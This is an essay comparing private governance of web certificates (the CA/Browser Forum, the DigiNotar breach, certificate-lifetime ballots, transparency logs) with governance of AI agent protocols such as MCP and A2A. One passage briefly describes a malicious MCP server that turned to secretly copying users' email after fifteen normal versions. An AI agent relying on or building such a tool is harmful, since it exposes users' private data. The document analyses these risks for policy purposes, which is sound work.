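# Private consortia as governors of AI agent protocols, and the lessons of web certificates

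## Website certificates and AI agent protocols: the background

A website certificate is a digital document that lets a browser confirm it has reached the real website. Certificate authorities, which may be companies or non-profits, issue them, and the makers of browsers and operating systems decide which authorities to trust. Governments had little part in building this system, which the firms have worked out among themselves since the mid-1990s. Since 2005 they have done so partly through the CA/Browser Forum ("the Forum"), a voluntary body where authorities and browser makers vote on common rules.

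AI agents now raise a similar problem. An agent is a program in which a language model acts for its user through other software, for example by reading files, sending mail or buying things. Agents communicate with that software and with one another through protocols, which are agreed formats for exchanging messages. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a private consortium that started work in December 2025, maintains the leading protocols. Like the Forum, it has no legal power over anyone.

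### What a certificate proves

Encryption on the web relies on pairs of keys. A site publishes one key and keeps the other secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can read it. But a thief can publish his own key and claim it belongs to a bank. Grindal, Mueller and Srivastava explain in *Non-governmental Governance of Trust on the Internet* that certificates address this problem by binding a public key to an identifier, such as a domain name, in a document signed by an authority that should have checked the applicant first.

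How much a certificate authority checks depends on the grade of certificate. For an ordinary certificate, which uses the basic grade, domain validation, the authority sends a message to the domain and sees whether the applicant can answer it. This proves only that the applicant controlled the domain at the time, so an attacker who has taken over a domain by fraud can pass the test. Organisation validation and extended validation add checks on the business behind the site. No grade covers the site owner's conduct, so a swindler can get a valid certificate for his own domain, and the browser will encrypt the card numbers that victims send him.

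When a browser connects to a site, the site sends its certificate. The browser checks the name, the dates and who signed it. The signer is usually an intermediate authority, whose own certificate is signed by another authority. The browser follows these signatures up to a root, a certificate that its owner signed for itself. Since no higher authority vouches for a root, the browser looks it up in its root store, the list of authorities that the browser or operating system trusts by default. The page loads if the root is on the list, and otherwise the user sees a warning.

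So the whole chain depends on a list that a software company wrote. In *Web PKI and the Private Governance of Trust on the Internet*, Srivastava, Grindal and Mueller count six such lists, from Apple, Microsoft, Mozilla, Google, Oracle and Java, and call two of them relatively minor. A root program is the team that decides who gets onto a list, together with its written policy. Root programs require audits, and root owners keep their signing keys offline in physically secure places.

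### Who depends on whom

The system has four parties. Certificate authorities issue certificates, and website operators, called subscribers, obtain and use them. Browser makers run the root stores, and users visit the sites.

An authority outside the root stores has almost nothing to sell, because browsers would warn visitors about its certificates. Subscribers need certificates that all the major browsers accept, so they too depend on the root stores, though they deal only with the authority. Users depend on the browser for nearly everything, since few have heard of the authority behind their bank's website and most could not judge it if they had. Browser makers depend less on the others, but a browser that blocks too many sites can lose annoyed users to a laxer one. According to Grindal and colleagues, this gives browser makers a reason to tighten rules together, so that none loses users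 by being strict.

A site with a rejected certificate still works, but browsers warn visitors about it. Srivastava and colleagues describe this warning, and the visitors it scares away, as the system's only real means of punishing anyone. The penalty is enough because a shop cannot afford to have its customers see such a warning.

Only certificate authorities and browser makers can vote in the Forum, which had 55 authorities and 11 browser makers as voting members in 2023. Millions of subscribers have to rely on the authorities to look after their interests, and billions of users have to rely on the browser makers. Users' interests are better matched with those of their representatives, because browser makers do not compete in selling certificates and gain from a web that people feel safe using. An authority gains from selling certificates whether or not it issues them carefully.

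### Why the weakest authority set the level of safety

Browsers would accept a certificate for any domain from any authority in their root store. A bank might pay the most careful authority and gain no protection, because an attacker could go to the least careful one for a certificate in the bank's name. Security economists call this a weakest-link problem.

An attacker needs to breach only one authority, so the risk grows with the number of authorities. Suppose, hypothetically, that there are 55 authorities, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious breach in a given year. The chance that at least one is breached that year is 1 − 0.99^55, or about 42 per cent.

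Competition weakened security further, because customers could compare prices but could not see how well an authority guarded its keys. An economic analysis by Arnbak, Asghari and others, which Grindal and colleagues discuss, described a "race to the bottom" and firms that pushed the cost of breaches onto subscribers and users. For the first ten years, from 1995 to 2005, authorities issued certificates with no common rules, according to a practitioner whom Grindal and colleagues interviewed. Rules for the most expensive grade of certificate came in 2007, but a general set was still in draft in 2011, when an authority with weak security was breached.

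### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority whose customers included the Dutch government. The security firm Fox-IT investigated a break-in there, first for the company and then for the interior ministry. Fox-IT's *Black Tulip* (2012) reports that an intruder entered the outer network on 17 June 2011, reached the machines that signed certificates on 1 July and produced the first forged certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, revoked the forgeries it could find and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the break-in, but it did not tell the browser makers.

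DigiNotar had missed one forged certificate, which was valid for any address under google.com. For weeks someone used it to intercept traffic between Google and users who were almost all in Iran, where intercepted mail could put the users themselves in danger. Fox-IT counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95 per cent of them Iranian, but warned that this was a very rough guide to the number of people. It also identified 531 forged certificates but did not claim to have found them all, because the intruder had controlled all eight signing servers and DigiNotar kept the logs on those same machines.

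A Gmail user in Iran raised the alarm on 28 August, when he posted a warning from Chrome on a Google support forum. Chrome caught the forgery because it ran an extra check on Google's own certificates. The standard check, which protected nearly every other site, would have accepted it.

Google then alerted Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, which had released updates removing DigiNotar's root by late on 30 August, according to Nightingale's "Fraudulent *.google.com Certificate" (2011). Microsoft removed the company's roots from its own trust list, according to *Fraudulent DigiNotar SSL Certificate* (2011), a notice from US-CERT, the American government's computer emergency team. At the Dutch government's request, Mozilla at first exempted the certificates that DigiNotar issued for public services, because the government had assured it that they were safe. Mozilla ended the exemption days later,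 after the government withdrew its assurance. On 6 September Mozilla also marked DigiNotar's certificates as explicitly distrusted, because a certificate could still pass if another authority had cross-signed it. A court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September, 23 days after the forum post.

Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives three reasons for removing DigiNotar: the company had kept quiet about the forged certificates, nobody knew how many there were, and attackers were using them. Earlier that year another authority, Comodo, had also issued fraudulent certificates, but it reported them at once and Mozilla kept it on the list. A reader complained under the post that Mozilla had acted as judge, jury and executioner, and that innocent DigiNotar customers would suffer. Daniel Veditz, answering for Mozilla, conceded the harm to customers but rejected the rest: "DigiNotar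 does not have a right to a trusted root in Mozilla products." That was presumably right as a matter of law. It also meant that a software maker could end a company's business within days, without a hearing, and in this case most people welcomed this.

### What MCP and A2A do

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, connects agents to tools. Before MCP, each pairing of an agent with a tool might need its own connecting code. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) describes an MCP server as a program that offers tools or data, and a host application as the product that runs the agent, such as Claude or ChatGPT. Inside the host, components called clients each maintain a connection to one server. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, connects agents to other agents.

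Suppose a user asks an assistant to prepare for a client meeting in Lisbon. The host application has already requested a list of tools from each connected server, with a plain-language description of each tool and a specification of its inputs. The model uses the descriptions to pick a calendar search. The host sends the server the tool's name and the date, and the server runs the search and returns the entry. A few more calls fetch the related emails and documents. To book the flight, the assistant uses a travel company's agent. That agent uses A2A to publish an "agent card", a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it. The assistant reads the card, hands over the task of booking a flight under a certain price, and waits for the result. It doesn't need information about the other agent's model or tools.

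A2A is in use, though there is less evidence of its use than of MCP's. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that Huawei uses it between Celia, the assistant built into its operating system, and agents inside apps, and that Tencent's WeChat is adopting it so that phone assistants can start messages and calls.

Neither protocol ensures that the other party is trustworthy. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) describes an unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark that worked normally for fifteen versions and then began secretly copying users' mail to an outsider. A certificate would have been little help, because users were still connected to the program they had chosen, even though the program had changed.

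### How large MCP has become

Estimates of the number of MCP servers run from a few hundred to nearly eighty thousand, depending on what one counts. Bucknall and colleagues cite over 70,000 potential servers by February 2026, and note that the internet took about two decades to reach a comparable number of hosts. The figure comes from Stein (2026), *How are AI agents used?*, which gathered 73,338 candidates, mostly from the code-sharing site GitHub. Stein then removed duplicates and entries that no GitHub user had starred, and used a language model to filter out entries that were not servers. This left 19,388 servers, which offered 177,436 tools in total.

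The newest and larger count, *MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026), lists 78,302 candidate projects as of 23 June 2026. It covers more sources than Stein did and does not yet measure how many of its entries are false positives, so the difference between the two totals is poor evidence of growth. Servers that respond on the open internet are a different population. *Exposed by Design* (2026) cites a May 2026 scan that found over 21,000 MCP-related endpoints, but its own July scans confirmed only about 640 active servers, which it treats as a lower bound. About twenty thousand genuine public projects in early 2026 seems a fair estimate. None of these counts includes servers inside company networks.

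Use of MCP is growing quickly. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put monthly downloads of the MCP developer kits above 400 million, four times the level at the start of the year. Many of these downloads are machines reinstalling software, so the figure is not a count of users. ChatGPT users called MCP tools 98 times as often in August as in January, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), which gives no absolute number. Using downloads as a proxy for use, Stein estimates that tools that alter something, rather than look it up or analyse it, rose from 27 to 65 per cent of use between November 2024 and February 2026.

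Against all those servers, Anthropic's own directory for Claude, a catalogue of tools that users can switch on, listed just over 950.

### Private consortia and formal standards bodies

Bucknall and colleagues borrow a distinction between formal standards organisations, industry consortia and standards that a single company promotes. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a formal organisation. National standards institutes send delegations to it, and governments recognise its standards. A consortium is an industry-led group that writes standards without that recognition. The Forum and the AAIF are both consortia. The AAIF is a fund within the Linux Foundation and had 305 member organisations by October 2026, according to Agentic AI Foundation (2026). MCP began as a company standard, run by Anthropic alone, and became a consortium standard when Anthropic donated it to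 the AAIF.

A standard's official status does not determine whether people use it. In the 1980s ISO and its telephone-industry counterpart developed a full set of networking standards, backed by the European Community and large manufacturers. The internet's protocols, which came from a looser community that insisted on working code, won out decisively. By the early 1990s many of the ISO committees were coordinating their own work by internet email. One part of the official set that survived is X.509, the format of the certificates that websites still use. Although formal bodies defined this format, private firms came to decide whose signatures on certificates count.

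The Forum's rules have force because browser makers can remove an authority that breaks them. This is gatekeeper leverage, the power to make others follow rules by threatening to cut them off from users, and browser makers used it against DigiNotar. It is unclear whether anyone holds comparable power over agent protocols. The AAIF might, because it keeps the specifications, or the companies whose host applications and directories determine which tools an agent can reach, or possibly nobody does. If somebody does, it also matters whether the instruments that browser makers and the Forum developed (common rules, short mandatory lifetimes for certificates, public logs, withdrawal of trust) would work on tools whose danger lies more in their behavior than in their identity, and what would go wrong when private companies used them.

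## How browsers and certificate authorities make rules, and how certificate lifetimes fell

The Forum began as an attempt by established certificate authorities to get rid of cheaper rivals. By 2005 GeoTrust and GoDaddy were selling domain-validated (DV) certificates, the basic grade, so cheaply that the business was moving to high volumes and thin margins. Comodo, one of the larger authorities, called a meeting in New York. A participant told Grindal and colleagues that its ostensible purpose was to "come up with a plan to kill DV Certs". Under the plan, browsers would accept only certificates for which the authority had also checked the organisation behind the site. The race to the bottom on price provided a safety argument for this, but the established firms also stood to gain.

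The plan failed. The meeting turned into an ongoing, informal discussion between certificate authorities and browser makers, and domain-validated certificates became the most common kind on the web.

In April 2011, shortly before the DigiNotar break-in, the Forum published a draft of general rules for public comment. That November, its members finished the first version of the Baseline Requirements, the minimum rules for issuing publicly trusted certificates. This version took effect on 1 July 2012. The rules cover how an authority checks applicants and protects its systems, what a certificate contains, which algorithms and key sizes are acceptable, and what auditors look at. Members have amended them about twice a year since.

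In November 2012 the Forum adopted bylaws drafted by Kirk Hall, then at the certificate authority AffirmTrust. The Forum has never incorporated, and the bylaws describe it as "simply a group of CAs and browsers" that communicates or meets from time to time.

### How a ballot passes

A member proposes a change with the backing of other members. After at least a week of discussion, the members vote for a week. To pass, a ballot needs two thirds of the votes cast by authorities and more than half of those cast by browser makers. Abstentions count towards neither share, but they do count towards the quorum, which is more than half of the recently active members.

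Either group can therefore block a rule. It takes 11 authorities if 30 vote, or two browser makers if four vote.

Open splits are rare. Of 192 ballots since 2013, Grindal and colleagues found that 174 reached a quorum and 156 passed. Authorities voted down four ballots that the browser makers supported, the browser makers voted down eleven that the authorities supported, and both groups rejected fifteen. (These figures add up to 186, which matches neither total, so the small numbers are only roughly right.)

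The high pass rate probably overstates how well the two sides agree, since few members will bring a proposal to a vote if they expect to lose. The splits are also less balanced than they look, because browser makers that lose a vote can still impose the same rule through their own root programs, an option authorities don't have.

### Who enforces the rules

The Forum can't punish anyone itself, so the root programs enforce its rules. Under the policy of Google's Chrome Root Program (2026), every authority in the browser's root store must follow the latest Baseline Requirements, and no single organisation, including Google, can grant exceptions. The policy also includes stricter rules set by Google. Google decides at its sole discretion how to respond when an authority breaks either set of rules, and it can remove the authority from the store.

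One of the Forum's most active participants described it to Grindal and colleagues as "a place for the root stores to coordinate their policy" and to hear what certificate authorities think of it. That seems about right, and the coordination is useful. If one major browser accepts certificates for up to 398 days and the others for up to 825, a site that wants to work for all its visitors has to use one that lasts no more than 398 days. The strictest large root program therefore sets the rule for everyone, whether or not the others agree, as the long dispute over certificate lifetimes shows.

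### Why a certificate's lifetime matters

Every certificate has a start date and an end date, and browsers reject it after the end date. The Baseline Requirements limit the time between the two. Site owners tend to prefer a long lifetime because renewal is a chore, but browser makers prefer a short one because a certificate only records what was true on the day the authority issued it.

Mozilla's *Reducing TLS Certificate Lifespans to 398 Days* (2020) gives three reasons for short lifetimes. Someone who steals a site's private key can impersonate the site until the certificate expires. A domain can change hands, leaving its previous owner with a working certificate for somebody else's site. Long lifetimes also keep old cryptography in use. Certificates signed with MD5, a hash function that attackers had learned to exploit, took five years to disappear because certificates could last that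 long. Those signed with SHA-1, another such function, took three years.

An authority can cancel a certificate early by revoking it, but the browser then has to find out. It can download lists of revoked certificates or ask the authority about each one as it loads a page. Both methods have worked badly at the scale of the web. Queries slow pages down, often go unanswered, and reveal to the authority which sites a user visits. A browser can check a certificate's end date without a query, because the date is in the certificate.

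Authorities also seldom revoke certificates. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) followed 675,000 certificates that outlived the domain names they covered. Authorities revoked only 4.3 per cent. The median certificate stayed valid for 75 days after the name had lapsed, and most had 90-day lifetimes. The paper estimates that limiting lifetimes to 45 to 47 days would roughly halve the problem.

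### From five years to 398 days

The first Baseline Requirements limited certificate lifetimes to 60 months, and the limit fell to 39 months in April 2015. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 185*, which Ryan Sleevi of Google proposed in February 2017, would have cut it to 398 days, or a year plus about a month's grace. Twenty-four certificate authorities voted against the ballot, and only Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates, voted in favour. The browser makers split, with Google and Mozilla in favour, Microsoft and the Chinese company Qihoo 360 against, and Apple abstaining.

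Three weeks later the authorities passed their own compromise. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 193* (2017), proposed by Chris Bailey of Entrust Datacard, set the limit at 825 days, about 27 months, from March 2018. Authorities approved it by 24 votes to none and browser makers by five to none.

Google tried again in 2019. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2*, usually called SC22, revived the 398-day limit, and its text gives an argument that is easy to check. An authority may check an applicant once and rely on that check for later certificates. Under the 2018 rules it could do so for 825 days. Suppose it makes a mistake on day 0. On day 825 it can still issue a new certificate on the strength of the faulty check, and that certificate is good for another 825 days:

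825 + 825 = 1,650 days, or about four and a half years.

With both limits at 398 days the total would have been 796 days, a little over two years.

All seven browser makers that voted supported the proposal, including Microsoft and Qihoo 360, which had opposed the idea in 2017. The authorities voted against it by 20 to 11, with two abstentions. Three of the eleven in favour, Buypass, SHECA and Comodo (by then renamed Sectigo), had changed sides since 2017. The proposal failed because it needed two thirds of the authorities' votes, or 21 out of 31.

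The official results page reports that the ballot failed, but further down it wrongly says the ballot met the threshold in both groups. The same sentence appears in the notice for Ballot 193, where it was true, so someone probably copied it from there.

### Apple acts alone

In February 2020, Apple announced at a Forum meeting that its software would reject certificates issued on or after 1 September if their lifetimes exceeded 398 days. Apple made this change without a ballot. Entrust's *Apple Announces 398 Day Maximum Certificate Lifetime* (2020) warned that Safari would not trust an over-long certificate, and that Apple might also stop trusting the issuing authority's root. Entrust had voted against SC22 five months earlier.

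Clint Wilson confirmed the plan on Apple's behalf in *About upcoming limits on trusted certificates* (2020), posted to Mozilla's public mailing list on 3 March. In the discussion that followed, Kathleen Wilson of Mozilla wrote that she would have preferred the Forum to agree the change, but that "the ball is already rolling". Others objected to how Apple had gone about it. Nick Lamb, a regular on the list, complained that Apple had told a room of insiders first and left everyone else to rely on hearsay. He had just corrected someone who believed that existing two-year certificates would stop working on iPhones after a year.

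The authorities' more practical complaint was that they couldn't find the rule. Doug Beattie, who had backed the 825-day ballot for the authority GlobalSign, pointed out that Apple's email, support article and published root policy all differed, and that the policy did not mention the change. Ten weeks later, in *Upcoming limits on trusted certificates*, Adriano Santoni (2020) was still asking Apple to publish whether an over-long certificate violated its root policy.

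None of this slowed the change. Google announced the same limit in June. In July Mozilla wrote that it intended to adopt the limit whether or not the Forum did. Mozilla had surveyed every authority in its program, and all of them planned to comply by September.

In Grindal and colleagues' reading of the episode, browser makers served the public while certificate authorities defended private interests. That is fair to the browser makers but a little hard on the authorities, which had a commercial interest but were also the only voters speaking for the website owners who would have to do the extra renewals.

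### Why a browser can enforce a date in code

A lifetime limit is unusual among the Baseline Requirements because a browser can check it without relying on the authority or an auditor. The browser subtracts the certificate's start date from its end date and rejects the certificate if the result is more than 398 days, or 34,387,200 seconds. Chrome's code labels this failure ERR_CERT_VALIDITY_TOO_LONG, according to TechBeacon's *Google, Apple, Mozilla enforce 1-year max certificate expiration*. Browsers can't check most of the other rules this way. For example, a browser can't tell from a certificate whether the authority's staff checked a company's registration, or whether they keep the signing key in a safe.

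According to Google's *Certificate Lifetimes*, the check took effect in Chrome 85, and company administrators cannot switch it off. It does not apply to certificates from the private authorities that companies run for their internal systems. Certificates issued before 1 September 2020 kept working until they expired.

The authority writes the start date, so it can backdate a certificate to escape a new rule. According to the text of SC22, past and present Forum members had done this more than once. Chrome therefore also applies the limit to any certificate that first appeared in the public certificate logs on or after the cut-off, whatever its start date.

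Firefox apparently had no such check in early 2020. Wayne Thayer, who had recently left Mozilla, argued on the mailing list that the policy was useful even without one, since anybody could spot an over-long certificate in the logs and the authority would have to file a public incident report. Lamb replied that a check in code also protects the customer. A site owner who installs a faulty certificate and sees it fail can ask for another immediately, but if somebody notices the fault a month later, the authority has to revoke a certificate already in use.

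### The Forum catches up

In July 2020 the CA/Browser Forum voted on *Ballot SC031*, titled "Browser Alignment", which added rules that browser makers had already set in their individual root programs to the Baseline Requirements. Mark Goodwin (2020) notes in *Certificate Lifetimes Reduced to One Year* that these rules included the 398-day limit. Certificate authorities voted 15 to 4 in favour, and browser makers voted 5 to 0.

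Seven of the fifteen, among them GlobalSign and GoDaddy, had voted against SC22 ten months earlier. Their votes for SC31 don't show that they had changed their minds, because SC31 bundled several rules together and the lifetime limit was going to apply in September anyway. The ballot also helped the authorities. According to its text, an authority that wanted every browser's trust had to follow "the union of the most-restrictive policies", and one rulebook is easier to work from than several. Browser makers gained too, because auditors check authorities against the Baseline Requirements but don't routinely check them against each root program's extra rules.

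### Let's Encrypt and automatic renewal

In 2017 Let's Encrypt was the only certificate authority to support a 398-day limit on certificate lifetimes. Its own certificates already lasted 90 days. Two Mozilla employees had started the project in 2012 with people from the University of Michigan and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. It opened in 2015, and browsers accepted its certificates from the start because IdenTrust, an established authority, cross-signed them.

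Let's Encrypt could issue certificates for free because software did nearly all the work. Its founders developed a protocol for this, the Automatic Certificate Management Environment (ACME), which is now an open internet standard. The site owner installs a small program on the web server. The program asks the authority for a certificate, and the authority responds with a challenge, such as a random code to place at a certain address on the site or in the domain's DNS (Domain Name System) records. If the authority finds the code, it issues the certificate. The program installs the certificate and automatically repeats the process before the certificate expires.

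According to Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* (2026), the founders chose a 90-day certificate lifetime because it was short enough to push people towards automation and long enough for those who still had to renew by hand. They cared more about encrypting every site than about automating renewal on every site.

By January 2023, 61 per cent of the certificates that Grindal and colleagues sampled came from Let's Encrypt. This was roughly the reverse of what participants in Comodo's 2005 meeting had hoped for. Commercial authorities survived, mostly by moving towards the higher grades, which require checks of company documents and are harder to automate. *Assessing SSL/TLS Certificate Centralization* (2025) found that 62 per cent of certificates in the European Union, and 64 per cent in the BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa and newer members),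 already lasted about 90 days.

Google has since required that, from 15 March 2027, every authority in Chrome's root store be able to issue and renew each type of website certificate it sells without manual steps, apart from checks on people and businesses. Google added this rule to its own policy without a ballot.

### The vote for 47 days

The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) went much further than SC22, cutting the limit on certificate lifetimes from 398 days to 47 in three steps. Apple's Clint Wilson proposed it, with backing from Google, Mozilla and Sectigo. The authorities approved it 25 to 0 in April 2025, with five abstentions, and all four browser makers that voted were in favour. Of the authorities that had voted against SC22, six now voted yes and three (Entrust, SECOM and TWCA) abstained.

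The authorities may have changed their position because renewal had become easy, or because they had learned in 2020 that a no vote would not stop the browser makers. There is some evidence for the second explanation. The Chrome Root Program's *CA/Browser Forum F2F 64* (2025), a slide deck for a Forum meeting on 25 March, lists shorter lifetimes among Google's aims for web certificates, with a note that the aim "could be addressed by SC-081 (if passed)". Voting opened shortly after the meeting. The slides also show that Google had met some earlier aims through ballots and others through its own policy. An authority reading them could reasonably have guessed that Google would shorten lifetimes through its own policy if the ballot failed.

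But resignation doesn't explain all of the support. Sectigo co-sponsored this ballot, though under its old name it had opposed the much milder Ballot 185. The sponsors had also offered more time, with four years between the vote and the final limit, and had left room to change the schedule if problems appeared. Certificate authorities probably accepted the rule partly because automation had made it bearable and partly because the browser makers' leverage had made it hard to avoid.

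The table shows the schedule. The dates for the last three steps come from DigiCert's *How the 199 day limit affects reissues duplicates and renewals*. The renewal figures are calculated as if a site renews each certificate two thirds of the way through its life, as Let's Encrypt recommends.

| Certificates issued from | Longest lifetime | Renewals a year | Where the limit came from |
|---|---|---|---|
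| July 2012 | 60 months | 0.3 | First Baseline Requirements |
| April 2015 | 39 months | 0.5 | First Baseline Requirements |
| March 2018 | 825 days | 0.7 | Ballot 193 |
| September 2020 | 398 days | 1.4 | Apple, then SC31 |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 2.7 | SC-081v3 |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 5.5 | SC-081v3 |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 11.6 | SC-081v3 |

The ballot also shortens the time for which an authority can reuse a check that the applicant controls a domain, from 398 days to 10. The sum from 2019 now comes out differently. If an authority makes a mistake in 2029, it can rely on the faulty check for 10 days, and the last certificate that it issues that way lasts 47 days:

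10 + 47 = 57 days.

A mistake that could once last four and a half years will be gone in eight weeks. Mistakes about the business behind a site can last longer, because certificate authorities may reuse their checks of the business for 398 days. In the worst case, such a mistake will last 398 + 47 = 445 days, or nearly fifteen months.

### How the first step has gone

The large commercial authorities moved early. On 24 February 2026, DigiCert began issuing certificates with a maximum lifetime of 199 days, one day under the new limit. Sectigo's *Shorter validity periods for TLS Certificates and Domain Validation reuse* announced the same maximum from 12 March. Most of the web was unaffected because its certificates already last 90 days, which is within both the 200-day limit and the 100-day limit that follows. These limits affect the third or so of certificates with longer lifetimes, which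 often belong to large organisations with older systems.

How those organisations are coping is harder to judge. In a May 2026 survey of 1,001 technology managers in the United States, Britain and Australia, DigiCert (2026) found that 40 per cent had suffered downtime because of badly managed certificates and that 30 per cent were still not actively preparing for shorter lifetimes. DigiCert sells certificate-management software, so it benefits from such worries. The survey's timing is a bigger problem. A 199-day certificate issued on 24 February expires on 11 September, so no full-length certificate under the new limit had expired by May, and the reported outages came from the old, longer lifetimes.

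Shorter lifetimes could prevent some outages and cause others. Long lifetimes were already causing outages, as the sponsors of SC22 pointed out in 2019, because people forget a job that comes round every two years, or the person who knew how to do it has left. But an organisation that misses one renewal a year may well miss more when it has a dozen to do.

The 47-day limit will apply to everyone, including Let's Encrypt. *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* sets out Let's Encrypt's schedule. Site owners could choose 45-day certificates from May 2026. The default falls from 90 days to 64 in February 2027 and to 45 in February 2028, when Let's Encrypt will also stop relying on domain checks more than seven hours old. Most of its users don't need to do anything, but some have set their software to renew every 60 days. That worked with 90-day certificates, but once certificates last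 45 days, it will leave a site with an expired certificate for about two weeks in every cycle.

### What website owners object to

The authorities' main objection was that shorter lifetimes would burden customers and disrupt their businesses. Paul Walsh made the case for website owners on Mozilla's mailing list in 2020, asking why an owner should have to prove its identity again when an authority had already established it and nothing had changed. Each extra check costs somebody time and money, and in his view the people who wanted the change had to show that it was worth it.

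Kathleen Wilson answered that people commonly buy domain names for a year at a time. An owner who passed the check last year may not have renewed the name, and somebody else may now have it. Google answered the objection about price by saying that many authorities had promised to supply the extra certificates at no additional charge. That answers only part of the objection, since much of a large organisation's cost lies in finding and replacing its certificates. BetaNews' *96 percent of organizations worry about the impact of shorter certificate life* reports a survey in which only 28 per cent of organisations had a complete list of their certificates.

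A sharper reply in the text of SC-081v3 is that the Baseline Requirements have always obliged authorities to revoke certain faulty certificates within 24 hours. Any site might therefore have to replace its certificate in a day, and a site that can do that can easily cope with a 47-day lifetime. This is right about the rules, but it was never a very accurate description of what organisations could do, as the ballot's text concedes.

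The owners with the best case are those whose equipment can't run the renewal software. In DigiCert's survey, 25 per cent of managers named incompatible older systems as a barrier to automation, more than named any other. Even on modern systems, the renewal program needs standing access to the web server or to the domain's records, which many companies guard closely. The Forum has approved a new method of checking domains that should help. The owner publishes one lasting record that the authority can rely on at each renewal, so the program no longer needs permission to change anything.

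On balance the shorter limits look justified, because they improve security and free software already renews certificates for most sites. But users get most of the benefit, while the burden falls on the subscribers with the oldest equipment, who have no vote in the Forum.

### A rule without a ballot

The Forum had at least debated and voted on the rule that Apple imposed in 2020. In February 2025 Google made a rule about what else a website's certificate may be used for, and the Forum had never voted on it.

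A certificate lists its permitted uses. Server authentication lets a website prove its identity to a browser, and client authentication lets the program that opens a connection prove its identity to the server. Many certificates allowed both, and some companies relied on this to connect their systems to one another. Version 1.6 of Chrome's policy provided for removing any root whose certificates served purposes other than identifying websites, so authorities that wanted to stay in Chrome's store would have to drop client authentication from their website certificates.

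Google privately sent the authorities a draft in November 2024, and 19 replied with 98 comments. After Google revised the draft, eight of them sent 21 more. By March 2025 every authority in the store had confirmed that it would comply. The companies that used the certificates had no part in this process unless an authority raised their concerns.

Google had reasonable grounds for the change. Ivan Ristić (2025) explains in *Web PKI Ditches TLS Client Authentication* that if software fails to check a certificate's list of permitted uses, an attacker can use the certificate for something its issuer never intended. The Flame malware, discovered in 2012, exploited a dual-purpose Microsoft certificate system to forge signatures on Windows updates. Mixed uses also delay improvements. Ryan Hurst, a security practitioner, recalls in Unmitigated Risk's *The WebPKI and Client Authentication Are at a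 Crossroads* that payment terminals that relied on the same roots as websites delayed the retirement of SHA-1 for years. Both writers support the change, though Ristić suspects that Google mainly wanted to move fast without worrying about other people's systems.

The change caused problems outside the browser. Cisco's Expressway, a product for connecting calls, used the same certificate for incoming and outgoing connections, and Microsoft Teams and some Zoom customers had similar trouble. Companies can run private authorities for their own systems or for a few known partners. Hurst argues that this doesn't help firms that need to recognise many parties they don't know, and he expects AI agents that call services across company boundaries to make this need more common. He notes that the Forum first seriously discussed whether publicly trusted client certificates should have common rules only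 after Google had acted.

In February 2026, Google published version 1.8 of its policy, which postponed the deadline for website certificates from 15 June 2026 to 15 March 2027. The large authorities had already begun to comply, and some continued despite the delay. Let's Encrypt kept 8 July 2026 as the last day for client certificates (*Upcoming Let's Encrypt Profile Changes On May 13, 20th, and 27th*, 2026), while DigiCert used the extra time and will stop on 1 March 2027.

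HARICA, a Greek authority that serves many universities, had copied the June 2026 deadline into its published policy. When Google postponed the deadline, HARICA updated its internal schedule and its public announcement but forgot the policy. From 15 June it was issuing certificates that Chrome and the Forum allowed but its own policy forbade. According to HARICA's *Issuance of Server TLS Certificates with id-kp-clientAuth KeyPurposeID against CP/CPS* (2026), an outsider reported the mismatch on 15 July. The Baseline Requirements gave HARICA five days to revoke the affected certificates, and on 20 July it revoked 63,525 of them in 17 minutes.

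The certificates were harmless, but auditors and browser makers judge an authority partly by whether it follows its published policy, and that test would mean little if the authority could ignore the policy whenever the result was safe. Google's team called the incident wholly avoidable and asked HARICA for software that automatically compares certificates with the policy. While reading the policy, the team also noticed what looked like a second mismatch, which HARICA confirmed.

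CESNET's *Information on HARICA Incidents* (2026), a notice from the Czech academic network, told administrators that a second round of revocations would follow on 25 July. Those who had just replaced their certificates because of the first mistake had to replace them again. The notice says the rules come from the Forum, which it describes as "primarily controlled by Google, Apple, Microsoft, and Mozilla". The bylaws contradict this by letting certificate authorities block any ballot, but the browser makers got what they wanted on lifetimes and client certificates.

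## How public logs expose wrongly issued certificates

After the DigiNotar break-in, nobody knew how many forged certificates existed, partly because the company kept its logs on machines that the intruder controlled. In *Certificate Transparency* (2013), the Google engineers Laurie, Langley and Kasper proposed public logs that anyone can read and submit certificates to. The logs are append-only, so an operator can add entries but can't alter or remove old ones without leaving evidence. A site owner who finds a certificate in the logs that he never requested for his domain knows that something has gone wrong.

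The logs don't stop an authority from issuing a bad certificate, but they make it hard to do so in secret.

### How a certificate gets into a log

Before issuing a certificate, the authority signs a precertificate, a draft with the same details as the final certificate plus a marker that makes browsers reject it. The authority sends the draft to several logs. Each log checks that the signatures lead back to a root it recognises, which keeps out junk, and stores the whole chain as proof of who signed.

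The log then returns a signed certificate timestamp, the operator's signed promise to add the entry within a fixed period, by convention 24 hours. The timestamp comes back at once, so the authority doesn't keep its customer waiting. It puts the timestamps into the final certificate and sends it to the website.

When a browser connects to the site, it checks the timestamps against a list of logs that its maker trusts. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires two timestamps for a certificate that lasts up to 180 days and three for a longer one, from at least two different log operators. If a certificate has too few, Chrome shows a warning instead of the page. From March 2027 no new certificate may last more than 100 days, so two timestamps will be enough for all of them.

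Finally, somebody has to read the logs. A monitor is a program that downloads every new entry and looks for particular names. A site owner can run one or subscribe to a service such as SSLMate's Cert Spotter.

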